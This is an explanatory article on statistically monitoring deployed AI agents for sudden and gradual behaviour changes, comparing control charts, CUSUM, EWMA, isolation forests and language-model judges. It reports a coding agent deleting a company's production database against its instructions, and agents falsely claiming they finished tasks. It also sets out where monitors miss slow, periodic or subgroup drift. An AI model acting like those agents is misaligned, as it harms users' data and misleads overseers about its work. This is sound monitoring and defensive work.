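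The same problem appears in *Q-TRACE* (2026), a system for detecting eavesdroppers on quantum communication links. Some of its tests compare a recent block of measurements with the 48 measurement windows before it. Others compare recent measurements with those from when the link was first set up. An attack that builds up over more than 48 windows can evade the first group, but the fixed-reference tests eventually catch it. The system uses both because equipment also drifts slowly without an attack, which makes the fixed-reference tests less sensitive. An AI agent's work can also change for legitimate reasons, so this example doesn't settle which baseline its operator should choose.

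A rolling baseline can still detect some changes. A jump from a stable level scores about as high as it would on a fixed chart, so the reading of 17.5% in case A would usually trigger an alarm. The start of a steep climb can also trigger one while most of the window still holds readings from before the change. If the example agent's escalation rate began to rise by σ (2.1 points) every day, the typical score would peak at about 3.4 on the sixth day, then fall as the window filled with drifting readings.

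Accelerating trends can also go undetected. If the excess over the old rate grows by a constant percentage each day and there is no noise, a 30-day window gives a score of about 2.8 for 10% daily growth, which would not trigger an alarm, and about 3.3 for 15%, which would. A rise of the same number of percentage points each day, as in case B, would not trigger an alarm however far it went.

### An average that hides a subgroup

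An overall rate can stay near its baseline while the rate for one type of task changes sharply. Suppose that 20 of the example agent's 200 daily tasks are refund disputes, and that its escalation rate for them rises from 10% to 30% while nothing else changes. The overall rate rises from 10% to 12%, as in case B, and a daily chart of it is just as unlikely to raise an alarm.

A chart of refund disputes alone would show the shift much more clearly. If the rate changes by d in a fraction f of the tasks, the overall rate moves by only fd, while the subgroup's rate moves by d. The subgroup's noise is larger by a factor of 1/√f because it contains fewer tasks, so the shift relative to noise is 1/√f times as large on its chart as on the overall chart. For a tenth of the tasks, that factor is 3.2, which raises the shift from 0.94σ to 3σ. The subgroup's chart would raise an alarm when seven or more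 of the day's 20 disputes were escalated, which would happen on about 39% of days by the exact binomial calculation.

Opposite changes in different groups of tasks can cancel out in an overall metric. If the agent began to escalate 15% of one half of its tasks and 5% of the other half, the overall rate would remain 10%, and no amount of data on that rate would reveal the change. Average run length can likewise stay the same if runs on easy tasks get shorter and runs on hard tasks get longer.

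The faults in Claude also affected only some of its traffic. In the 2025 incident, Anthropic found that one faulty operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server processes together).

The idle-session bug of spring 2026 affected an even narrower set of sessions, because an unrelated change in how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic says its engineers therefore missed the bug even when they tested external builds, and that finding and confirming the cause took over a week. A separate metric for resumed sessions would have concentrated the effect, but an operator would have needed a reason to define that subgroup before the bug existed.

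Charting every possible subgroup increases the number of false alarms. Fifty independent charts with three-σ limits would produce about one a week, even if the agent never changed. Small groups also have noisy rates, so a group with two tasks a day may need weeks of data before its rate is informative.

Software can search for the affected groups so that an operator doesn't have to guess them. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes a tool that compares a model's accuracy in a reference window with its accuracy in a later one and picks out the subgroup where the two differ most. This can uncover a hidden change, but averaging over time still delays the signal. In an example with windows of five batches each, the signal lagged behind the start of the drift because the later window still contained unaffected batches. The delay depends partly on window size.

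### Small shifts across many metrics

A change may be small in every metric but large when the metrics are considered together. An agent that has become more cautious might escalate tasks, call its search tool and ask questions slightly more often, and write slightly longer answers. An operator who checks each metric separately may dismiss all four increases.

Suppose an operator monitors 12 independent metrics, and each shifts by 0.94σ. With ordinary three-σ limits, at least one chart has about a 21% chance of raising an alarm on a given day. Twelve charts also produce 12 times as many false alarms as one. Widening the limits to about 3.7σ brings the combined false-alarm rate back to that of one chart, but it reduces the daily chance of catching the change to 3.5%.

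A joint test can use all 12 deviations together. It squares each metric's distance from its baseline, measured in standard deviations, and adds up the squares:

Q = z₁² + z₂² + … + z₁₂².

If nothing has changed and the noise is normal, Q averages 12 and exceeds 30.1 with probability 0.0027, the false-alarm rate of a single three-σ chart. If all 12 metrics shift by 0.94σ, the average rises to 22.7 and Q exceeds 30.1 on about 17% of days. That is five times as often as the separate charts would signal at the same false-alarm rate.

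The calculation assumes that the metrics are independent, but agent metrics rarely are. For example, runs with more steps usually use more tokens, so step count and token count partly repeat the same evidence. A joint test has to account for this correlation.

*Monitoring of process and risk-adjusted medical outcomes using a multi-stage MEWMA chart* (2020) applies a multivariate EWMA chart to linked stages of medical care, where a change in one outcome can affect a later one. In its simulations, the chart detected shifts in pairs of coefficients sooner than shifts in a single coefficient. The paper also considers small shifts in several parts of the process that together change an overall outcome.

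Pooling helps less when only one metric has moved. If the escalation rate shifts by 0.94σ and the other 11 metrics stay the same, the joint test raises an alarm on only 0.5% of days, compared with 2% for a three-σ chart of escalations alone, because the other metrics add only noise. *Q-TRACE* addresses this problem with two kinds of test. A general test covers 96 quantities and can in principle respond to any measurable deviation, but this breadth makes it less sensitive to each particular one. A second test concentrates on nine directions in which physical changes to the equipment could plausibly move the data. An operator of agents could similarly test for the combination of changes that a known failure would produce, such as more retries, longer runs and more escalations when a tool becomes unreliable.

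### Is there a speed below which drift goes unnoticed?

The calculations so far give only the probability of an alarm. A 2026 preprint claims to have found a clear boundary between detectable and undetectable drift in experiments with simulated robots. The experiments tested how quickly a robot's sensor readings have to deteriorate for its own monitoring to detect the change.

The four robots had learned to move by trial and error in a physics simulator. Each had a world model, a neural network that predicted its next sensor readings. The researchers added a growing error to the sensor readings and monitored the gap between the predicted and observed readings. They tried three families of detector, based on z-scores (distances from the mean in standard deviations), variance and percentiles, with world models of three sizes. Each condition ran for 80 episodes.

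The detection rate followed an S-shaped curve in every combination. The detectors treated the error as normal variation below a certain drift rate and raised alarms quickly above it. The researchers conclude that a sharp threshold exists "universally", and that its existence and sharpness are properties of the world model rather than the detector.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. An ordinary control chart produces the same kind of curve with no world model at all. Suppose the example agent's escalation rate rises steadily for 40 days, with normal noise and a fixed upper limit of 16.4%. The chance of at least one alarm is:

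| Daily rise in the escalation rate | Chance of an alarm within 40 days |
|---|---|
| 0.02 points | 10% |
| 0.05 points (case B) | 26% |
| 0.1 points | 78% |
| 0.2 points | over 99.9% |

When drift is ten times faster, the chart goes from almost never raising an alarm to almost always raising one. Any detector with a fixed limit and a limited observation period should behave roughly this way, so the S-shape alone is weak evidence about world models. The table also shows why a claim that drift is "undetectable" must specify a time period. A rise of 0.02 points a day would reach 16.4% within a year if it continued.

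Even in the robot experiments, the threshold varied between environments. The detector's settings explained 89% to 97% of the variation in the threshold (on a logarithmic scale) within each environment, but only 45% across environments. The researchers attribute this gap to differences in how strongly each robot's prediction error responds to a given drift. An operator therefore couldn't take a safe drift rate from one system and apply it to another.

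None of the three detector families keeps a running total of small deviations, as a CUSUM does. The researchers did try a CUSUM, but it raised false alarms in more than 95% of episodes without drift, and they call such methods "fundamentally unsuited" to this signal. They argue that a CUSUM assumes stable noise, whereas the world model's prediction errors wander even when the sensors are working properly. This is a real difficulty, and agent metrics can wander too. But the false-alarm rate also depends on the alarm limit, and a higher limit, set from drift-free episodes, would have lowered it. The result shows that one version of CUSUM was badly calibrated for these robots, not that accumulating evidence would fail to lower the threshold.

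Evidence from wireless networks is less clear-cut. *Drift-Resilient Predictive Interference Management* (2026) tests a detector that tracks how often a network is in each of several states. The detector found an abrupt step in interference within a few hundred samples and took about ten times as long to find a gradual ramp, so slowness mostly delayed detection. In two scenarios where only the network's load changed, it missed the change in 22% and 26% of runs. Its speed depended on how sharply the change shifted the states it tracked, rather than on the size of the change.

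The robot experiments also showed that no detector picked up drift that rose and fell in a regular wave. For one robot, steadily growing drift raised the power of the prediction-error signal to about 200 times its baseline level, while periodic drift left it at 0.8 times the baseline, no higher than with healthy sensors. A better detector will not help if the signal it monitors contains no trace of the change.

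Some periodic changes can still be detected, though. An escalation rate that alternates between 8% and 12% from week to week has a long-run average of 10%, but the variance of its daily readings is nearly double the baseline variance. *Q-TRACE* includes a test for such cases that adds up squared deviations, so highs and lows cannot cancel out. It also proves that if a change leaves the distribution of every measurement exactly as it was, no monitor of those measurements will raise an alarm more often than it would by chance, so detecting the change requires measuring something else.

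Some robots failed before any detector could respond. The one-legged hopper fell at nearly every drift rate, and the drift was detected only when it was fast enough to trigger an alarm before the fall. In one condition, the robot fell within 25 steps without an alarm. The researchers recommend external monitoring for such fragile systems. In that condition, an external monitor would also have at most 25 steps to act, so it would need a faster signal than the robot's own.

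The study is a single preprint on walking robots with small, simple world models and artificial drift, and the researchers say its results may not generalise to other architectures or to natural changes. Language-model agents differ from these robots in almost every component. The most transferable part is the method of introducing drift at several known speeds and measuring how often and how soon the monitor responds. An operator could do this with recorded escalation counts by adding a small artificial rise to an ordinary period and rerunning the alarm rule.

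## Which designs catch sudden changes?

A sudden change often shows up in a single reading or run, so a detector can judge each one separately. Such detectors range from a control chart of one metric to a language model that reads a suspicious run from start to finish. They don't add up small deviations over time, so they are poor at finding slow drift such as case B.

### The Shewhart chart

A Shewhart chart is the conventional control chart, with three-σ limits around the baseline mean. In case A, the 35 escalations bring that day's reading to 17.5%, which is 3.5σ above the baseline, so the chart raises an alarm the same day. An unchanged agent would escalate 35 or more tasks on only about one day in 1,300, by the exact binomial calculation. If the agent always receives 200 tasks a day, the operator doesn't have to wait for the day to end, because the 33rd escalation already puts the day's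 reading above the limit.

The chart can miss smaller one-day faults. If a fault raised the true escalation rate to 15% for a day, the chart would have about a 30% chance of catching it. At 20%, the chance would be 91%.

The limits also depend on how many tasks arrive each day. With 50 tasks, σ doubles to 4.24 points and the upper limit rises to 22.7%. With 800, the upper limit falls to 13.2%. An operator whose volume varies should recalculate the limits daily, because fixed limits will raise false alarms on quiet days and miss real faults on busy ones.

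If tasks influence one another, these limits are too narrow. One remedy is to estimate σ from the readings themselves, as the average absolute difference between successive days divided by 1.128. If that average is seven escalations, σ is 6.2 instead of 4.2 and the upper limit is between 38 and 39, so Case A, with 35, would raise no alarm.

### Robust limits

A baseline period can contain bad days. Suppose the operator calculates limits from nine days with 20, 16, 23, 18, 25, 60, 21, 15 and 19 escalations, where the 60 came from a tool outage. The outage raises the mean to 24.1 and the standard deviation to 13.8, so the upper limit is 65.6 escalations. Case A is far below that limit, and even the outage day falls below it, at 2.6 standard deviations above the mean.

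A three-σ rule can't flag any reading, however extreme, when the mean and standard deviation are calculated from ten or fewer readings that include it. In a sample of n readings, none can be more than (n − 1)/√n sample standard deviations from the mean, and this limit is below three when n is ten or less, so more data would help.

A robust score avoids the problem by using medians, which a few extreme values barely affect:

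score = (x − median)/(1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the readings from their own median. The constant 1.4826 makes the denominator match σ when the noise is normal. For the nine days above, the median is 20 and the MAD is 3, so the denominator is 4.4 and the upper limit is 33.3 escalations. Case A scores 3.4 and raises an alarm.

This protection makes the MAD less efficient on clean, normally distributed data, where it needs about 2.7 times as many readings as the standard deviation to estimate σ equally well. The MAD also fails for rare events. If an agent deletes no records on most days, the median and the MAD are both zero, so the score is undefined. A fixed rule, such as an alarm on any deletion, works better for that metric.

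### Limits for the hour and weekday

Many metrics follow a weekly or daily pattern. Suppose the example agent normally escalates 16% of its tasks on Mondays and 9% on other days, which still averages 10% over the week. With a single upper limit of 16.4%, nearly half of all ordinary Mondays would raise an alarm. A Thursday with 31 escalations (15.5%) would not, although that rate is more than three σ above the normal Thursday rate.

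Separate limits fix both errors. The upper limit becomes 23.8% on Mondays and 15.1% on other days. A reading of 17.5%, as in case A, is then normal on a Monday but 4.2σ too high on a Thursday.

Hourly limits can catch short faults that a daily total hides. If a tool fails for an hour and the agent escalates all eight tasks it receives in that time, the day's expected total rises only from 20 to about 27, well inside the daily limits. But in normal hours with eight tasks, all eight would be escalated by chance only about once in 100 million hours.

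Each of the 168 hours in a week yields only one reading a week, so collecting a history of 20 readings for each hour would take nearly five months. The operator may well change the model or prompt in that time. An approach that needs less history estimates one effect for each day of the week and one for each hour of the day, then adds them. This requires about 30 estimates instead of 168, but assumes the daily pattern has the same shape on a Sunday as on a Monday.

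### Outlier scores and isolation forests

A control chart follows one metric, whereas an outlier score rates a whole run on many features, such as its duration and the number of steps, tool calls, tokens and errors. The isolation forest, a common way to calculate this score, needs no examples of faults because it relies on unusual runs being easy to separate from the rest.

The algorithm takes a random sample of runs, often 256, and picks a feature at random. It then picks a random value between the lowest and highest in the sample and splits the runs into those below the value and those above it. It keeps splitting each group in the same way until every run is alone or the tree reaches a maximum depth. The result is one tree, and the forest usually contains about a hundred. A run's score is

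s = 2^(−h/c),

where h is the average number of splits needed to isolate the run and c is the average for a sample of that size, about 10.2 for 256 runs. An ordinary run scores about 0.5, and a run that takes very few splits scores close to 1.

Suppose 255 runs used between 5 and 20 tool calls and one used 400. A random split between 5 and 400 has a 96% chance of falling above 20, so the first split on this feature almost always isolates the unusual run. If tool calls are the only feature, h is close to 1 and the score is above 0.9. If the forest also uses nine features on which the run is ordinary, it picks tool calls for only a tenth of its splits. Isolation then takes roughly six or seven splits, and the score drops to about 0.65. Adding irrelevant features therefore makes outliers harder to find.

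Faulty runs that resemble normal ones are also hard to isolate. *LLM as an Algorithmist* (2025) uses code written by a language model to generate such hard-to-isolate anomalies near the edge of the normal data, where isolating a point takes many splits. *Benchmarking Anomaly Detection Across Heterogeneous Cloud Telemetry Datasets* (2026) reports that smooth shifts of the whole distribution also have little effect on the score.

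The choice of features matters a great deal. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested an isolation forest on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Each run was represented by the average of its steps' embeddings, which diluted any single wrong step. The forest flagged 70% of the anomalous runs (recall), and 43% of the runs it flagged were anomalous (precision). Its F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.53. Flagging every run would have scored about 0.63, because nearly half the runs in the test were anomalous.

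On the same data, a neural network that processed the steps in order reached an F1 score of 0.92, and four language models acting as judges reached 0.81 to 0.95. The language models took 0.6 to 0.9 seconds per run, compared with less than a millisecond for the forest. GPT-5 made the anomalies by inserting invalid steps into good runs, so the anomalies may be easier to spot than natural faults.

### A language model as second reader

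That difference in speed and cost is a reason to combine the two, with a cheap statistical test for every run and a language model for the unusual ones. Google's Agent Anomaly Detection, in private preview in September 2026, works this way. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a first layer of statistical tests and small machine learning models that picks out unusual sessions. A second layer uses a language model to examine those sessions and explain its verdict in plain language. A third layer can check individual tool calls and their settings in cases that need closer study.

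Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user asking an inventory agent to list 100 items at a time. The agent calls its listing tool repeatedly, from a different starting point each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. This may cause no errors and break no explicit rule. The first layer flags the session for the number and repetition of its calls. The second reads the full exchange and identifies systematic scraping. The system then reports resource exhaustion of critical severity, with a probability of 95%, and recommends measures such as limiting how often that user can call the tool.

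The second layer is useful in this example because the number of calls alone would not distinguish scraping from an agent stuck in a loop. But Google's documentation gives no error rates, so the 95% is hard to interpret. The language model also receives only the sessions that the first layer flags, so if the first layer catches 80% of faulty sessions and the language model recognises 90% of those, the system catches 72%. The first layer could easily miss a harmful run that makes only a few calls, all to familiar tools.

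### Why most alarms can be false

A user who retrieves an entire catalogue might also be carrying out an authorised stock check. The data company Snowflake found many such cases in 2026, when it reviewed 610 internal sessions that its own detector had flagged as possible cyber misuse:

| Result of the review | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
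| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flagged sessions were confirmed cases. Counting every candidate and unresolved session as real would raise the figure to 8%. If each review took ten minutes, reviewers would have spent nearly five hours per confirmed case. Most of the false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake cautions that these figures do not measure accuracy in production, and a review of flagged sessions can't show how many cases the detector missed.

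Low precision does not necessarily mean that a detector is bad. It also depends on the base rate, the share of all runs that are faulty. If π is the base rate, r the recall and f the share of healthy runs that the detector flags by mistake, then

precision = πr/(πr + (1 − π)f).

For a detector that catches 90% of faulty runs and flags 1% of healthy ones, this gives:

| Share of runs that are faulty | Share of alarms that are real |
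|---|---|
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 48% |
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% |

If one in 1,000 of the example agent's runs is faulty, a faulty run occurs about once every five days, and the detector flags about ten healthy runs in the same period. Catching every faulty run instead of 90% would raise the precision only from 8% to 9%, but reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

A second reader can provide that reduction if it clears nine out of ten false alarms, which requires its mistakes to be largely independent of the first detector's. Legitimate security work may look suspicious to both, and then the second reader will clear fewer false alarms.

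### Error rates for whole runs

Base rates also affect how to read published results. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied customer-service agents that claimed to have completed a task when they hadn't. It compared a simple classifier of word patterns with language models that judged the same kind of run. When each flagged the 10% of runs it rated most suspicious, the classifier had 72% recall and 50% precision, and the best judge had 13% recall and 58% precision.

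The judge's slightly higher precision is misleading because the judge and the classifier were tested on sets with different base rates. The classifier's figures imply that about 7% of its runs were false successes, which matches the full collection of 616 false and 8,146 true successes. The judges worked on a smaller set in which nearly half the runs were false successes. The judge's results imply that it flagged about 8% of the true successes, so at a base rate of 7% its precision would be about 11%. The unequal base rates also distort the recall comparison, since a judge that flags 10% of runs when almost half are false successes can't catch much more than a fifth of them. The classifier still did better overall, because it caught far more false successes while flagging only about 5% of the true ones.

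Recall can be meaningless on its own. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk and showed a language model judge only the user's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so the judge had no way to detect them. Its recall on those faults was still 34% to 76%, because it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the flag rate on the original runs from the flag rate on the faulty ones. For faults that broke the outcome, recall was 84%, but this difference was 39 percentage points.

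Training a model to detect anomalies can help. *TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) inserted errors, loops and needless steps into correct runs and trained a small language model to find them. The trained model reached 82.9% precision and 82.5% recall, while the recall of untrained models ranged from 28% to 70%. It identified the first faulty step in 54% of cases, whereas no untrained model reached 10%. However, half the test runs were anomalous, so if the reported precision is for detecting anomalous runs, the model also flagged about 17% of normal runs.

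Fixed checks can catch some faults without a language model. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, used two such checks. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the data its tools had returned, and the other confirmed that the agent had made every required call. The recalculation alone caught 60% of failures, and the two checks together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. A statistical monitor of the same runs caught 54% of failures and flagged 17% of healthy runs. In a separate test, a language model caught 55% of failures and flagged 5% of healthy runs. It caught every case in which the agent strayed from its goal but only 18% of cases in which a tool returned corrupted content. The statistical monitor caught all of the corrupted-content cases.

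Fixed checks work only where the correct result can be computed, but they need no baseline. The monitor needs one. When Dubey calibrated the monitor on one language model and applied it to another, it performed no better than chance and flagged 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating it on the new model largely restored its performance. An operator who replaces an agent's model should therefore expect to recalibrate this kind of detector before trusting its alarms.

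The table below applies the base-rate formula to these results, assuming one run in 1,000 is faulty. The studies cover different faults, so the table is not a ranking.

| Detector | Faults caught | Healthy runs flagged | Alarms that would be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-pattern classifier (Advani) | 72% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Best language-model judge (Advani) | 13% | 8% | 0.2% |
| Trained model (Liu and colleagues) | 82% | 17% | 0.5% |
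| Language-model judge (Dubey) | 55% | 5% | 1.0% |
| Statistical monitor (Dubey) | 54% | 17% | 0.3% |
| Recalculated totals (Dubey) | 60% | 0 of 63 | at least 1.3% |

The last figure is only a lower bound because, even with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, the true false-alarm rate could be nearly 5%.

A detector can also detect a fault without raising an alarm. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) examined a deployed food-ordering agent using generated conversations. Human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in one batch of 100 conversations, and the automatic quality gate caught none of them. Yet in a set of 220 conversations, the language model grading them had noted suspected bugs in 125. Of those notes, 114 concerned cart contents or order confirmation. The grading form had no category for either, and the model filed 113 of them under "brand voice". Even a correct category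 would not have triggered the gate, which responded only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed tests. An operator can find such gaps by inserting a known fault and checking whether an alarm reaches a person.

### Faults that need a check beforehand

An alarm is useful only if someone can still act on it. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. Most of the details come from a post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. According to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, he wrote that the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credentials problem during a routine task in a test environment. It responded by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using access unrelated to the task. The volume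 also held the latest backups.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds and that Railway required no confirmation. Farrant (2026), in *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*, reports an outage of more than 30 hours, though Crane later confirmed that the data had been recovered. The agent had instructions not to run destructive commands without the user's approval. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the rules it had broken, but a model's account of its own past behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it.

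At PocketOS, a single tool call did the damage. A daily chart of deletions would have raised an alarm hours too late, and even an instant alarm would have given a person only seconds to respond. Google's system would not have stopped the call either, because it analyses sessions outside the live path, so an application can use its findings to block only later tool calls.

A check before the action avoids this problem. Railway could have required a person to confirm the deletion or kept deleted volumes recoverable for a few days, and PocketOS could have given the agent credentials that did not permit deletion. These measures require no baseline of normal behavior. A high rate of false alarms is also tolerable if the measures apply only to rare, irreversible actions. If an agent makes 2,000 tool calls a day and five of them would delete something, a person has to confirm only five. A language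 model could also practically check these calls, since Advani measured about four seconds per judgment, which is slow for every step of a run but acceptable before deleting a database.

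## Which designs catch slow, cumulative change?

In case B, no single day provides enough evidence of a change, so a monitor has to combine many days. The simplest way is to pool them, computing one rate from all their tasks, as a weekly or monthly reading does. Pooling m days multiplies the shift relative to the noise by √m. At 12%, the shift grows from 0.94σ for one day to 5σ for four weeks (5,600 tasks), and on average it reaches a three-σ limit after about ten days.

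It also matters how often the operator computes the average. Suppose every reading in case B equals its expected value. An operator who compares separate four-week blocks with the baseline sees a rise of only 1.8σ in the first block, because the climb has just begun. The alarm comes at the end of the second block, on day 56. An operator who recalculates the average of the last 28 days every morning gets an alarm on day 38. These figures, like the others for the example agent below, are calculated from the definitions of the two cases, not taken from a published study.

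Any fixed window suits some changes better than others. If the escalation rate jumped to 15%, the 28-day average would take seven days to cross its limit, because most of the window would still hold old readings. A shorter window would respond sooner to the jump but be less effective in case B.

### CUSUM

A CUSUM chart avoids having to choose a window. It converts each reading to a z-score, z_t, measured from the baseline mean, and updates a running total:

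C_t = max(0, C_{t−1} + z_t − k).

The total C_t starts at zero, and an alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit h. The allowance k is subtracted every day, so the total tends to fall while the agent is unchanged and to rise only if readings stay more than k above the baseline. Whenever the total would become negative, it resets to zero. *Statistical Process Control* (2026), a set of course slides, explains that a negative sum holds no useful information, and that resetting discards old evidence of normal behaviour. Without the reset, months of slightly low readings could push the total far below zero, and a later rise would have to make up that deficit before it could trigger an alarm. The formula is equivalent to adding up the excess from every possible starting day and keeping the largest sum.

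Operators usually set k to half the shift they want to detect quickly. With k = 0.5, the chart is tuned to a shift of 1σ, or 2.1 points, which is close to the final shift in case B. This k is often used with h = 5. For the example agent, the total then gains each day's escalations in excess of 22.1, and the alarm goes off when the total passes 21.2 tasks. A higher h reduces false alarms but lengthens delays.

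Without noise, the total develops as follows in case B:

| Day | True escalation rate | z | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 11.05% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 22 | 11.10% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| 30 | 11.50% | 0.71 | 1.02 |
| 40 | 12.00% | 0.94 | 4.38 |
| 41 | 12.00% | 0.94 | 4.83 |
| 42 | 12.00% | 0.94 | 5.27 (alarm) |

For the first three weeks, the rise is smaller than the allowance, so the total stays at zero. The total then grows faster and faster until the rate levels off, and the alarm goes off on day 42. By then the agent has handed over 90 more tasks than it would have at its old rate.

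In case A, the single reading of 17.5% has a z-score of 3.54, which raises the CUSUM total from zero to 3.04, not enough to trigger an alarm. If the next days are ordinary, the total falls by 0.5 a day and returns to zero within a week. A CUSUM can therefore miss a bad day that a Shewhart chart catches, which is one reason to run both.

Noise can make the alarm in case B earlier or later. Even if the total were at zero on day 40, the alarm would come 11 days later on average, assuming normally distributed noise. The Shewhart chart takes 50 days on average from the same point.

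The total can reach the limit even if the shift is no larger than k. When the shift equals k, the total has no upward trend, but noise eventually carries it to the limit, and the reset at zero keeps it from becoming negative. With k = 0.5 and h = 5, a shift of 0.5σ takes 38 readings on average to detect.

A CUSUM also gives a rough date and size for the change. The total last stood at zero on day 21, so the operator would start looking for causes around day 22, although the drift began three weeks earlier. The average reading since then is 11.6%, which understates the current rate of 12% because it includes part of the climb. Both estimates would be better for a step change. An operator who suspects drift should therefore look for causes well before the chart's estimated date.

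The formula above detects only increases. A second total, which adds −z_t − k instead, detects decreases. A falling escalation rate matters too, because the agent may have stopped handing over cases that need a person.

After a repair, the operator may want to know quickly whether it worked. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, describes a "head start" proposed by Lucas and Crosier in 1982, which restarts the total at h/2 instead of zero. This cuts the average delay for a 1σ shift from 10.4 readings to 6.4. The average time to a false alarm falls only from 465 readings to 430, because the total soon drops back to zero if the repair has worked.

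The Page–Hinkley test, which is common in software for data streams, is a close relative. It computes

S_t = Σ (x_i − x̄_i − δ), summed over i = 1 to t,

where x_i is a reading, x̄_i is the mean of all readings up to and including that one, and δ is an allowance. An alarm goes off when S_t rises far enough above its lowest value so far. With a fixed baseline mean in place of x̄_i, this is the same test as the CUSUM. The running mean makes a difference, though, because it absorbs some of the drift. Suppose the operator uses the same allowance and limit as before and starts the test on the day case B begins. The deviation from the running mean never exceeds 0.46σ, so without noise the test never raises an alarm. If the test has already run for 100 stable days, it raises an alarm on day 49, a week later than the CUSUM.

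### EWMA

An EWMA chart plots a weighted average in place of a total:

E_t = λx_t + (1 − λ)E_{t−1},

where E_0 is the baseline mean. With λ = 0.2, today's reading has a weight of 0.2, yesterday's 0.16 and the one before that 0.128. With λ = 1, the chart is an ordinary Shewhart chart. The limits are

μ ± Lσ√[(λ/(2 − λ))(1 − (1 − λ)^{2t})],

where μ is the baseline mean and L sets the false-alarm rate. The last factor narrows the limits during the first few readings, when the average has had little time to vary.

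With λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938, the upper limit for the example agent settles at 12.1%. In case B, the average would level off just below that, at 12.0%, if there were no noise. Noise makes it fluctuate around 12.0%, so it usually crosses the limit within a couple of weeks. A smaller λ allows a lower limit. With λ = 0.1 and L = 2.7, the limit is 11.3%, and the average crosses it on day 36 even without noise.

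Case A raises the value on the first of these charts from 10% to 11.5%, which is below the chart's limit. The chart would still narrowly miss Case A with λ = 0.4, which gives much more weight to a single reading.

An EWMA is easier to explain than a CUSUM because it is in the same units as the metric, so an operator can read it as an estimate of the current escalation rate. Some researchers have tried to improve the EWMA by smoothing the average a second or third time. *A Critique of a Variety of "Memory-Based" Process Monitoring Methods* (2021) finds that these variants are not worth the effort. An ordinary EWMA with a suitable λ had about the same false-alarm rate and was much faster at detecting changes that began after the chart had been running for a while, as they usually do with a deployed agent.

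### How quickly the charts respond

*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives average run lengths for a shift that occurs all at once and then lasts:

| Lasting shift | Shewhart, three-σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10 | 10 | 13 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
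| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The CUSUM detects a 1σ shift about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with fewer false alarms. For a 3σ shift, the Shewhart chart is slightly faster. The CUSUM and the EWMA with λ = 0.2 differ little, so an operator can choose whichever is more convenient.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. *Average Run Length (ARL)*, a guide from the software vendor SigmaXL, notes that for a Shewhart chart, the standard deviation of the time to a false alarm is about as large as the mean. False alarms are 370 readings apart on average, but about one in ten such charts raises one within the first 40 readings.

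The guide also warns that the usual run-length calculations assume that the operator knows the true baseline mean and standard deviation. This matters more for a CUSUM than for a Shewhart chart, because a small error in the mean is added to the CUSUM's total every day. Under a standard approximation for normal noise, the upward total alone raises a false alarm about once every 930 readings when the baseline mean is correct. If the operator has estimated the mean 0.1σ too low, at 9.8% instead of 10%, false alarms come once every 400 or so readings, and if the estimate is 0.2σ too low, about once every 200. Errors of 0.1σ are typical with 100 days of baseline data, and errors of 0.2σ with 25 days.

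Widening the limits can allow for the uncertainty. The textbook chapter does this with a method by Gandy and Kvaløy that repeatedly resamples the baseline data. In an example with 100 baseline readings, the method raises L for the EWMA from 2.938 to 3.384, which gives a 90% probability that the true average time to a false alarm is at least the intended 465 readings. The wider limits also make detection somewhat slower.

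### When the change is a slow climb

The table above covers sudden steps, but case B is a gradual climb. In *Evaluation of control charts under linear trend* (1991), Aerne, Champ and Rigdon calculated delays for a mean that keeps moving by the same amount at every reading. Knoth reproduces their figures in two help pages for statistical software, *Compute ARLs of Shewhart control charts with and without runs rules* and *Compute ARLs of EWMA control charts under drift*. The table below gives the average number of readings before an alarm. The Shewhart chart and the EWMA both average 465 readings between false alarms.

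| Rise per reading | Shewhart | Shewhart with four-of-five rule | EWMA, λ = 0.133 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01σ | 96 | 73 | 54 |
| 0.024σ (about the slope of case B) | 54 | 41 | 32 |
| 0.1σ | 19 | 15 | 13 |
| 1σ | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

The four-of-five rule also raises an alarm when four of five successive readings lie on the same side of the baseline and more than about 1.1σ from it. The limits for single readings are wider to compensate for the extra alarms this causes.

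At the slope of case B, the EWMA is about 1.7 times as fast as the Shewhart chart. For a lasting 1σ step, the EWMA and the CUSUM are about four times as fast. The advantage is smaller in a steady climb because the shift keeps growing until single readings cross the Shewhart chart's limit. The accumulated readings also contain less evidence than they would after a step, because the early ones are barely above the baseline.

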